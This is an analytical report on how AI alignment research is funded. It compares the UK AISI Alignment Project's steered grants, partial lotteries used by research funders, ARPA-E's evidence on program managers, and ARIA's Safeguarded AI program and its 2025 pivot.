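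The awards reached well beyond the usual AI safety groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including the effects of deliberately making a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make a trained model's properties easier to predict. Another Stanford team will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

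NSF steered an earlier round by narrowing its scope. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which opened in 2023 with about $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy, excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. This closed a loophole, since researchers can claim that almost any work on making AI more accurate also makes it safer. NSF awarded the first $10.9 million that autumn. It has moved closer to the ARPA model in its newer alignment work with AI Forge, which it shares with DARPA.

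Steering mostly shifts the bias toward familiar work from reviewers to the funder. UK AISI acknowledged that its list was most detailed in areas where its own teams and their collaborators had worked. Much of the alignment part concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Applicants could propose something else, but they would have had to persuade the same team in 1,200 words. Two of the UK AISI fund's outside advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it specifically for seeking provable guarantees. Whether this arrangement works better than an ordinary panel depends on whether that small group has good judgment about research, which peer review was supposed to make it unnecessary to know.

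Experts with nothing at stake are also hard to find in a small field. Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the fund's direction, founded LawZero, the nonprofit behind one of the 60 winning projects. That project is building an AI system that assesses how trustworthy its sources are and uses one component to check another's hypotheses. Under the published procedure, advisers had no part in scoring, and UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. But a rule against advisers whose organizations might apply would have excluded some of the fund's best-qualified advisers.

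### The second round

UK AISI said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs. The institute gave no reason. Irving and other members of the alignment team that had run the fund left to start Resolution. Irving left because of a family move back to California, according to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*. Even if the departures had nothing to do with the missing round, they point to a weakness of steered grants. A fund that depends on one team's knowledge is hard to repeat when the team leaves, while a conventional agency can easily replace a few panel members.

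Resolution's reasoning also counts against the grantmaking its founders did at UK AISI. Resolution thinks that science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. If separate groups swap ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few exchanges. Sixty grants spread over eight countries are close to the arrangement it warns about. A government that expects decisive AI progress within three years therefore has reason to prefer Resolution's approach. But Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, and it concedes that it may reduce the opportunities open to them. University grants can support these researchers if the funding lasts long enough, so a government that expects to need alignment researchers in the 2030s has reason to keep making grants.

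No results yet show how well UK AISI chose, since many of the projects may run into 2027 or 2028. When they end, the institute could learn something that NIH's records don't show, because it knows which 41 shortlisted teams it turned down. Some of those teams will have found money elsewhere. UK AISI could ask outside researchers to judge the work of the funded and rejected teams without knowing who won a grant. If the rejected teams did as well as the funded ones, the final panel added little, and UK AISI could drop it and save the months it took.

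## Partial lotteries for choosing between grant proposals

A partial lottery is one way to deal with reviewers' difficulty in ranking good proposals. Reviewers first judge which proposals are good enough, and the funder then draws some or all of the winners at random from those. A pure lottery skips the review, which makes it cheap to run and leaves no room for reviewers' prejudices, but it gives bad proposals the same chance as good ones. Pure lotteries are rare, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Some funders instead use a lottery only as a tie-break, following the reviewers' ranking and drawing lots only if proposals have the same score at the point where the money runs out. In a partial lottery, the funder also ignores differences in score within some range because it doubts that they mean much.

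Some funders reject the weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. Others also fund the strongest proposals outright and use the lottery only for those in the middle.

### The Swiss procedure

The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, introduced a draw in 2019 for fellowships that send young researchers abroad for two years. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a procedure for deciding which proposals should go into it:

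1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).
2. Statisticians fit a model in which a score is the overall average, plus the proposal's true quality θ, plus the panel member's tendency to be strict or generous, plus random error. A low score from a habitually strict member therefore counts less against a proposal.
3. They calculate each proposal's expected rank, which for proposal i is ERᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(θₖ ≥ θᵢ), summed over every other proposal k. If a proposal has two rivals, and a 30% chance of being worse than one and a 10% chance of being worse than the other, its expected rank is 1.4.
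4. Around each expected rank they put an interval that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank.
5. They set the funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers.
6. The funder pays for proposals whose intervals lie wholly on the better side of the line, rejects those wholly on the worse side, and draws lots among the proposals whose intervals contain it.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on five fellowship panels from February 2020. The medicine panel had 14 proposals to discuss and money for seven. Five were clearly above the funding line and five clearly below, so two of the other four would have been chosen by lottery. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn two winners from four proposals. In the other three panels, the funding line fell in a gap between proposals, so they needed no lottery.

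The draws were kept small by design. Heyard and colleagues called the 50% interval a "political choice" to limit the use of chance, since lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would have sent more proposals into the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reran the method on 353 Swiss project proposals from 2020. The method selected 28% outright and sent 3.7% into the draw, where about 13 proposals competed for seven of the 106 grants.

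The cutoffs for entering the draw can also make funding arbitrary. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of funding by more than 30 percentage points. In their analysis of Swiss grants, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because it changed which proposals were in the draw. The paper suggests a sliding scale instead. If u is a proposal's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, its chance of funding is p = wu + b, with values below 0 treated as 0 and values above 1 treated as 1. The funder chooses w, which sets how steeply chances rise with the score, and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With w = 2 and b = −0.6, a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance, 0.7 gives 80%, and 0.8 guarantees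 a grant.

### Does noise justify a draw?

Advocates of partial lotteries usually start with reviewers' disagreement. Fang and Casadevall, two of the critics of NIH's percentile scores, called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random," a line that Heyard and colleagues quote. But disagreement alone doesn't justify a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues proved that if a funder can put probabilities on how good each proposal is, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the choices it might produce, so it can't exceed that of the best choice. A proposal that scored slightly higher is slightly more likely to be better, so the funder might as well take it.

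Goldberg and colleagues defend lotteries for funders who can't assign such probabilities. If a funder has one grant and two proposals that reviewers can't rank, simply picking the first gives it no protection if that proposal is the worse one. Flipping a coin gives it a 50% chance of funding the better proposal, whichever that is. A lottery also saves panel members time, because they can stop arguing about proposals near the funding line. It removes bias too, but only from the decisions that the funder leaves to chance.

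### Applicants' time and the contest model

The largest possible saving is in the time that researchers spend writing proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treated a grant round as a contest that researchers enter by giving up time for research. A researcher whose idea has scientific value v chooses the strength x of the proposal to maximize

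(v₀ + v) η(x) − (1 − k) c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, and v₀ is the private reward for winning, such as a promotion. The research the applicant gives up to write the proposal is c, and k is the share of c that the applicant recovers because writing improves their ideas.

Good ideas are easier to write up well, so proposals help reviewers find them. As grants become scarcer, though, researchers must work harder on their proposals to keep the same chance of funding, or accept a smaller chance. Gross and Bergstrom showed that if reviewers judged perfectly and could fund only one of many proposals, writing the proposals would displace as much research as the grant funded.

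In a partial lottery where a fraction q of applicants qualifies and a fraction p wins, qualifying is worth only p/q of a grant on average, so researchers put proportionally less effort into their proposals. The science gained per grant, after subtracting the time wasted on proposals, then depends on q and not on p.

Suppose 100 applicants each submit a proposal that takes 72 hours to prepare. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that average from a German survey, with 39 hours spent by the applicant and 33 by collaborators. Suppose also that applicants and their collaborators choose to spend 72 hours when 40 proposals will win, and still spend 72 when only 10 will.

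| Funding rule | Grants | Hours per applicant | Total hours | Hours per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with 40% success | 40 | 72 | 7,200 | 180 |
| Competition with 10% success | 10 | 72 | 7,200 | 720 |
| Lottery in which 40 qualify and 10 win | 10 | 18 | 1,800 | 180 |

A proposal that qualifies for the lottery has a one-in-four chance of a grant, so each applicant spends a quarter as much time as in the competition for 10 grants. This saves 540 hours per grant, but the funder draws from the top 40 proposals instead of taking the top 10. If a grant funds 5,000 hours of research, the saving is about 11% of that time, so the lottery is better only if it lowers the average value of the winning projects by less than that. The drop could easily be larger where a few projects are worth many times the others.

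Gross and Bergstrom chose their parameters for illustration and knew of no data that compared the two systems. They had one suggestive case from Australia, where researchers spent more time on applications after the main medical research funder halved their length. This fits the idea that the value of the prize determines how much effort applicants make. A short form, like the Alignment Project's 1,200 words, may therefore save less time than it seems to. The model fits best where applicants have learned the odds over many rounds, and no alignment fund has yet run that many. It also leaves out reviewers' time and assumes a fixed pool of applicants.

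### What the trials found

In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's academy for the humanities and social sciences, began drawing the winners of its small research grants (up to £10,000) by lottery from all the applications its Fellows judged good enough, about 60% of the total. Applications then rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Applicants' total effort therefore fell only if they spent, on average, at least 45% less time on each application. In a later round, the British Academy (2025) made 212 awards from 1,200 applications.

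The share of applications from Asian or Asian British researchers rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so the lottery seems to have helped by attracting these researchers rather than by improving their odds once they applied. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

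The UK's Natural Environment Research Council funds its top proposals outright and chooses at random from the next band. UKRI, which oversees the UK's research councils, reports that this produced 112 awards from 606 applications over four rounds in 2023 and 2024 (UKRI, 2025). Differences in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were about half as large as under the council's earlier schemes, but chance could explain the change, and the council had also altered much else. Luck in the draw helped to narrow the gap in success rates between white applicants and others to 9 percentage points. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) estimates that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have closed the gaps, because panels had already rated a disproportionate share of proposals from under-represented groups below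 the fundable level.

New Zealand's Health Research Council, the first major government funder to use a lottery, has chosen the winners of its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. From 2013 to 2018, its panels declined 199 of 251 applicants. The other 52 entered the draw and 38 won, so only 14 were rejected by lottery. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed the applicants for *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), and most of those who answered accepted random selection. However, 61% of the winners answered, compared with 24% of those whom the panel had declined.

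Starting in 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had a jury choose some projects in its "Experiment!" program and drew others at random from the remaining eligible applications. Two outside evaluators interviewed grantees and compared awards before and after the change. According to the foundation, they concluded that the procedure suited research meant to break new ground and could make the grantees more diverse. Interviews with grantees are weak evidence that the lottery produced better research.

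A German foundation for university teaching held its lottery before the review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, invited 500 randomly chosen applicants to write full proposals, and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimated that this took 68% less staff time than reviewing full proposals from everyone who would have sent one. The estimate relies on applicants' guesses about whether they would have applied under that system. Applicants were almost evenly split over which system they preferred.

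After running simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how to fund research, judged in June 2025 that the evidence was "insufficient to suggest" that partial randomization is a highly effective tool (*A year in metascience (2025)*). Coe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that one of the unit's reasons was that reviewers still have to decide who enters the draw, which brings back many of the old problems. In 2025, researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) were still working out a standard set of outcomes for such trials, including project quality (Stafford, *Randomisation in funding allocation*, 2025).

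The UK government has since chosen to reduce the noise in reviewers' scores instead of accepting it, by having applicants review one another's proposals. It is extending this method to every UKRI council, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. In the unit's trial, the method shortened the time to a decision by about three months. It also made it easier to add reviewers, and the reliability of scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

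### Would a lottery suit alignment?

No funder of AI safety research appears to have used a partial lottery or published a proposal for one. Staff at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that awards about $5 million a year in AI grants, screen proposals and send the strong ones to technical advisers, according to its *Secure AI Grant*.

The Alignment Project could most naturally have used a lottery at its final stage, where 101 shortlisted teams competed for 60 grants. If five of the 101 proposals were far better than the rest, a lottery would have funded three of them on average. A panel with excellent judgment might have funded all five, and a panel with no judgment would also have funded about three. A lottery therefore funds more outstanding work than a panel only if the panel does worse than chance, which could happen if its members mark down unusual ideas. If the fund had paid for only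 20 projects, a lottery would have funded one of the five on average, so replacing a good panel with a lottery loses more of the best proposals when money is scarce.

A draw at that stage could not have helped any good proposals among the roughly 700 that UK AISI's staff had already rejected. A draw before the review, as in Germany, would not have helped either, because at the German odds an outstanding proposal would have had about a 9% chance of reaching a reviewer.

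The best argument for a lottery in alignment is that it could show whether reviewers can recognise good proposals. UK AISI could have scored the 101 proposals, put the scores aside and drawn the winners at random, which would have funded some low-scoring proposals as well as high-scoring ones. If the high scorers did clearly better, as judged by outsiders who had not seen the scores, the institute would have good reason to trust those reviewers next time. Comparing winners with losers would also show what the grants added. However, with 60 winners and 41 losers, the institute could reliably detect a difference in, say, the share of teams that produced a useful result only if it was at least about 28 percentage points.

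Partial lotteries would be cheaper to try with small grants for newcomers. Newcomers have few papers for reviewers to judge, so a draw discards less information, and a fund could make hundreds of awards for the price of a few large ones. For a £1 million theory project, a funder with any confidence in its reviewers would do better to use their ranking.

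## How the ARPA model works and what its record shows

The ARPA model relies heavily on one person's judgment, whereas a lottery limits the role of judgment. The US Defense Department set up the original agency, ARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and later renamed it DARPA. Most of the statistical evidence on the model comes from ARPA-E, a later agency based on DARPA, which the US Department of Energy has run since 2009 to fund high-risk energy technology. ARPA-E had funded more than 1,000 projects by January 2026, according to Executive Gov.

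### The life of a program

A program begins when the agency hires a scientist or engineer as program manager, usually for about three years. (At ARPA-E the title is program director.) The manager brings an idea for a program, or develops one in the first months, and then has to defend it. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for this purpose. In short form they are:

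- What are you trying to do, in plain words?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
- What is new in your approach, and why might it work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What midterm and final tests will show whether it worked?

At ARPA-E, colleagues challenge a pitched idea in person. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that former directors said the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

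The manager holds workshops to learn what researchers think is possible and who might do it, then writes a call for proposals around a technical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E's BEEST program asked for electric-car batteries that would cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when typical ones cost $800 to $1,200. The call left the method open. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that the agency chose nine of 74 proposals, and that the program's projects included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. The teams compete, but funding several of them also protects the program if any one approach fails.

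Each team then negotiates a budget and milestones. ARPA-E awards have averaged $2.3 million. Every quarter the team reports its results and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. If a team misses a milestone because the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, delay or drop it. If the team meets its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. Directors can also recommend increasing a project's funding, cutting it or ending the project early, and the law that created ARPA-E requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

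An ARPA manager decides what the program is for and is accountable for the result, whereas a grant officer mostly organizes reviews and follows the ranking. DARPA uses no peer review, because it worries that reviewers mark down the most novel ideas. ARPA-E collects reviews, but its directors don't have to follow the scores.

### Why managers leave

ARPA-E directors serve renewable three-year terms, and DARPA managers stay for three to five years. The UK's ARIA appoints Programme Directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). A manager who can't make a career at the agency has less reason to build a safe record there and less time to gather researchers who depend on continued funding. Departures also make room for people who know newer science. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive and a former DARPA manager, says a fixed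 term forces people to be decisive. This is testimony from people who chose such jobs, and no agency seems to have compared term-limited managers with permanent ones.

A drawback of term limits is that many ARPA-E projects outlive the director who chose them. Directors spend their first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects, designing a program and soliciting proposals, and projects usually last two to three years. In the National Academies' data, 70% of projects changed directors at least once. The committee found no sign that this hurt the projects, and those that changed directors were more likely to file a patent application. That comparison adjusted for each project's planned length but not for extensions. A project that overruns has more time both to change directors and to file an application, so the change of director may not explain the difference.

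### When the model should work

The ARPA model is meant for only some kinds of research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that it suits research that has a practical mission, concerns a technology that is immature but could improve a great deal, and takes place in a system that is bad at moving ideas from researchers to users. Alignment only partly meets each condition.

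The mission, AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, is clear enough, but a manager has to turn it into a target that a team can hit or miss. BEEST could do this because engineers agree on how to measure a battery's cost and weight. A manager who funds formal verification could do nearly as well, perhaps by asking for a machine-checked proof about a program of a given size at a tenth of today's cost. Nobody can yet write such a target for understanding why a model behaves as it does, and a substitute target can mislead, as Google DeepMind's team found with its sparse autoencoders.

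Azoulay and colleagues describe a technology's maturity with an S-curve, which plots its performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. The ARPA model belongs near the bottom of the curve, where a large improvement is possible but too uncertain for most companies to pay for. Most of ARPA-E's early projects started at levels 2 to 4 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use).

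Alignment work spans a wider range of levels. A theory of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors would be at level 1 at best, and any milestones would be guesses. Methods for reducing well-measured failures such as sycophancy are much further along, far enough for AI agents to improve them. Verification tools fall between these, as do lie detectors for AI models, which work in one laboratory but may fail on the next model. These look most like what ARPA-E funded. A manager would still have to keep reassessing each one's level, because general progress in AI can advance a technology without the program's help.

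Friction in the existing research system is the easiest condition to misjudge. Philanthropists now spend so much that a shortage of money may not be the problem. Limited access to the newest models is a problem, as is the distance between fields. An expert in program verification or the economics of contracts, for example, may never have met anyone who trains large models. DARPA managers deliberately fund researchers who had no connection with one another and bring them together, and an alignment manager could do the same. But the manager couldn't make a company give researchers access to its models, so unless the government secures access before the program starts, the teams may be unable to test their ideas.

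### What ARPA-E's data show

ARPA-E is unusual in collecting reviews and then departing from them, so economists can compare its choices with those a panel's ranking would have produced. Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 study covered 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each program, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had selected the same number by best average score.

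About 55% of the finished projects would not have been funded under that rule. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so their choices were closer to disregarding the reviewers than to following them. Among proposals with the same average score, directors favored those on which reviewers disagreed. A very high score from one reviewer raised a proposal's chances, but a very low score from another did not reduce them. The Alignment Project did nearly the opposite when it required proposals to pass all five of its criteria.

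The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others. Among 165 finished projects, those with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with an uncertainty range from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects whose lowest score was especially low were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was the only clear difference in 15 comparisons and could easily be chance.

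The directors may have seen merit that the reviewers missed, but the result would look the same if review scores were poor predictors of success, as the NIH data suggest they are among good proposals. Goldstein and Kearney also had no results from high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down. They could not test the main argument for discretion, that it finds a few enormous successes, because energy technologies take decades to spread and the study followed projects for six years at most.

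Directors could also extend or shorten a project, raise or cut its budget, or abandon it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that directors made such changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that directors had shortened or cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up about the same size. This is consistent with directors cutting the weaker projects, though the cuts themselves may explain some of the difference.

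The National Academies counted only 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%, although 39% of projects received at least one red rating. On average, project budgets grew by $0.2 million and schedules by half a year. A project with a red rating had a 34% chance of a better one the next quarter, so ending projects at their first red rating would have stopped many whose ratings were about to improve.

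The value of stopping projects early depends on how well the manager can tell which ones are failing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager funds 20 projects at $3 million each and two will succeed. If the manager stops none early, the program spends $60 million, or $30 million per success. Now suppose the manager reviews each project after it has spent $1 million and correctly identifies half of the 18 failures. Stopping those nine saves $18 million, and the cost per success falls to $21 million. But if the manager also stops one of the two good projects, the program spends $40 million on a single success, which is worse than stopping nothing. Battery teams can measure their batteries at the first review, but a team working on a poorly defined alignment problem may have nothing to measure yet.

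In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 startups that won awards in 2010 to see whether ARPA-E's support helped them. The study compared these startups with ones whose applications ARPA-E had rejected, ones funded by another office in the same department, and other young American clean-energy companies, for a total of 1,287. The rejected group included only applicants that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged, so it left out the weakest proposals.

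Goldstein and colleagues found that the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies from 2011 to 2014, after adjusting for age, type of technology, and earlier patents and investment. Startups funded by the other office had no such advantage, so public money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But ARPA-E's directors may have picked companies that were going to patent more anyway, or pressed them to file because the agency celebrates patents as a sign of success.

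The commercial results were weaker. The ARPA-E startups raised more venture capital, survived more often and were acquired or went public more often than rejected applicants, but were no more successful than similar companies that had never applied. The study included only 25 ARPA-E startups, so it could have missed a large effect. Its estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar companies raised. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports an ARPA-E spokesperson's objection that the study left out startups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored. The National Academies found "clear indicators" that ARPA-E was making progress toward its goals. That is a fair reading, but it does not show that ordinary grants would have achieved less.

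### What the DARPA stories leave out

Supporters of the model more often point to DARPA, which backed early work that led to the internet and the Global Positioning System (GPS). Such stories start from a success and look back for its causes. If the managers of failed programs had just as much freedom, that freedom can't explain why the famous programs worked. One DARPA failure was the Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 pursuing machine intelligence. It helped advance parallel computing but didn't come close to its main goal.

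Outsiders have trouble counting such cases. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of the networks that research programs form, describes ARPA-E as one of the few agencies of this type that publicly disclose what their projects produced. Even so, the study could cover only 61 projects.

DARPA also had a customer in the Defense Department, which could buy what the agency invented. In the case of GPS, the department paid for the satellites and used them long before most drivers had a receiver. The National Academies list this concentrated market as one of the differences between DARPA and ARPA-E, although defense is no longer the main buyer in many of the industries that DARPA works with. ARPA-E has no equivalent customer, which may help explain why its startups had many patents but no clear business advantage. The natural customers for alignment research are the few companies that train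 the largest models. They will adopt a method that makes their products better, but they may ignore one that only reduces a distant risk unless a regulator or a large buyer insists on it.

ARPA's early work on the internet also fits poorly with the modern model's quarterly reviews. In the 1960s, the computing office had 5–10% of ARPA's budget, and the agency's director focused more on missile defense and detecting nuclear tests. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* recounts that a manager with a good idea had to convince only two people. Managers then let their researchers work mostly undisturbed. Finding capable people and giving them this freedom is closer to HHMI's long appointments for biologists than to traffic-light ratings.

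### Betting on one manager's taste

The ARPA model puts the choice of problem in one person's hands. Suppose that a program chosen by an ordinary panel is worth 1, a program under a manager with good taste is worth G, and one under a manager with poor taste is worth B. If the agency has a probability p of hiring a good manager, the ARPA model does better on average when

p > (1 − B) / (G − B).

If G is 3 and B is 0.5, the ARPA model beats a panel only if more than 20% of the agency's hires are good. If only one candidate in ten has good taste and the agency can't tell which one, a panel is the better choice. But if G is 10, just over 5% is enough, and even hiring at random from the same pool beats the panel. So the claim that good taste is rare counts against the ARPA model unless good taste is also very valuable. People who call alignment preparadigmatic tend to believe it is both rare and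 very valuable, but the evidence for a value as high as 10 is mostly anecdotal.

One defense of the model is that an agency employs many managers, so no single mistake matters much. When the National Academies compared DARPA with ARPA-E, DARPA had nearly 100 managers and ARPA-E had about 15. No government has anything like that many managers working on alignment. Funding competing teams is not a substitute for having many managers, because the teams try different approaches to a problem that one manager chose. Extra managers help only if they think differently from one another. ARPA-E recruits its program directors mainly by word of mouth, and in a field as small as alignment that method could easily produce five managers who learned their research judgment from the same few people. An agency could reduce this risk by hiring one manager from verification, another from machine learning and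 a third who doubts the usual account of the alignment problem.

Short terms also limit the damage a poor manager can do, since that manager leaves after about three years. They make it easier to abandon a problem as well, because the manager who chose it has reason to keep believing in it, while a successor can drop it without admitting a mistake. The ARPA-E studies did not test this second advantage. But three years is a long time in AI, and the successor may need most of another year to learn the program before ending it.

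Milestones, the remaining safeguard, let the agency's leaders and outsiders see whether a program is working. They are good at showing when a team has failed to deliver what it promised, but much worse at showing when the promise was not worth making. For example, a team paid to improve sparse autoencoders in 2024 could have earned a green rating every quarter whether or not the work was worth funding. A manager can guard against this by setting some milestones that the team doesn't control, such as having an outside group plant a hidden fault in a model and testing whether the team's interpretability method helps people who didn't develop it find the fault.

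## Two ARPA-style alignment programs: Safeguarded AI and AI Forge

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program follows the ARPA model in relying on one manager's judgment. It started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027, and its plan and director both changed halfway through. AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, addresses some of the same problems but leaves most choices to a council.

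### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad," had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI systems trustworthy when ARIA made him a Programme Director. In early 2024, ARIA published his thesis, the founding argument for the program. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade people that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper," a system that lets an AI's output through only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

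For a power grid, such a system would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification, such as a limit on how much the AI may raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI proposes a controller for the grid, along with a certificate, a mathematical object that can exist only if the controller meets the specification.
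4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, which is much easier than finding it.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a backup controller can take over if they diverge.

People still have to trust the model, because a proof about a bad model of the grid guarantees nothing about the real one.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. The first was to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second to train AI systems to use those tools, and the third to apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single nonprofit for the training work. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for that funding.

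The areas depended on one another because the training team needed the tools and the applications needed the trained AI. A grant round rarely produces a plan like this, since no single applicant would propose all of it. But because of these dependencies, a change in one area would disrupt the others.

### The pivot of November 2025

Dalrymple described the change of plan in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, he told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer (CTO) that he would probably choose none of the teams. He now expected ordinary progress at AI companies to produce many of the capabilities the winner would have been funded to develop. The CTO asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple, who had not realized they could, quickly agreed, as did ARIA's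 then chief executive on a call soon afterward.

Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had also found more progress than expected. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than a single release.

ARIA later gave two more reasons. Ammann wrote in the revised thesis of May 2026 that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time to matter, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also said that AI progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan for applications, which was that AI companies might not make high-risk models openly available. In that case, gatekeepers could have been a way to offer such models safely.

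ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. Dalrymple had first meant them mainly for software that controls physical equipment, but ARIA widened their purpose to include ordinary software, computer hardware and systems of many AI agents. It dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and researchers learn sooner whether something works. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once traveled on dedicated wires.

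This idea had a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA program that Kathleen Fisher ran before becoming ARIA's chief executive. In HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now do much of that work.

Ammann then took over as Programme Director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. ARIA now accepts cybersecurity proposals all year and reviews them every quarter, though it may fund none in a given quarter. "Blue teams" build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, and an independent "red team" tries to break what they build.

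### Was the pivot a good decision?

Later events support Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved ordinary programming rather than proof-writing, and nobody can know what an £18 million team would have achieved. But a new nonprofit would have spent its first months hiring and then competed with companies that had far larger budgets.

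The same argument could count against funding the tools. If AI agents can soon do months of programming in hours, they might also write most of a verification toolkit in 2027, and money spent on one in 2026 would have bought little. ARIA's best answer is that somebody still has to decide what the toolkit should be able to express and how people will check what the agents produce. Dalrymple also wants AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit, so progress in AI could make it more useful.

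The decision was fast, but it depended partly on luck. Dalrymple had the authority to propose stopping and a year of evidence for doing so, but he did not propose it until a colleague suggested it. ARIA could rely less on luck by asking directors, before each large commitment, whether they would launch the same call today. Replacing the old plan took much longer than canceling it. Ammann published the new thesis about six months later, and the first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, leaving its winners less than 18 months before the program's end. Work on the tools continued in the meantime.

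The canceled call wasted some of the applicants' time. ARIA had asked for strong governance and security, so serious teams had to design an organization that was never created. But each team already had less than a 10% chance of winning, if there were five teams with equal chances and ARIA was more likely than not to choose nobody. Canceling early spared them a wait for a likely rejection, and ARIA had paid for the first phase.

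A reputation for canceling calls could hurt ARIA more in the long run. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, applicants who expect one call in four to be canceled put about a quarter less work into their proposals. ARIA could limit this effect by continuing to pay teams to write long proposals, or by promising compensation if it cancels.

ARIA treated teams with existing contracts better than applicants. Its first-phase application projects will run to their planned end, although only a few may be extended. One team working on applications, led by the startup HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. It would have been a natural candidate for the call that ARIA dropped.

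### How much still depends on the original bet

The handover from Dalrymple to Ammann brought little fresh judgment to Safeguarded AI. Ammann had helped run the program since before it began, and Dalrymple still advises it. ARIA had also allocated all the tooling money by May 2026, so Ammann could mostly redirect only the money left for applications.

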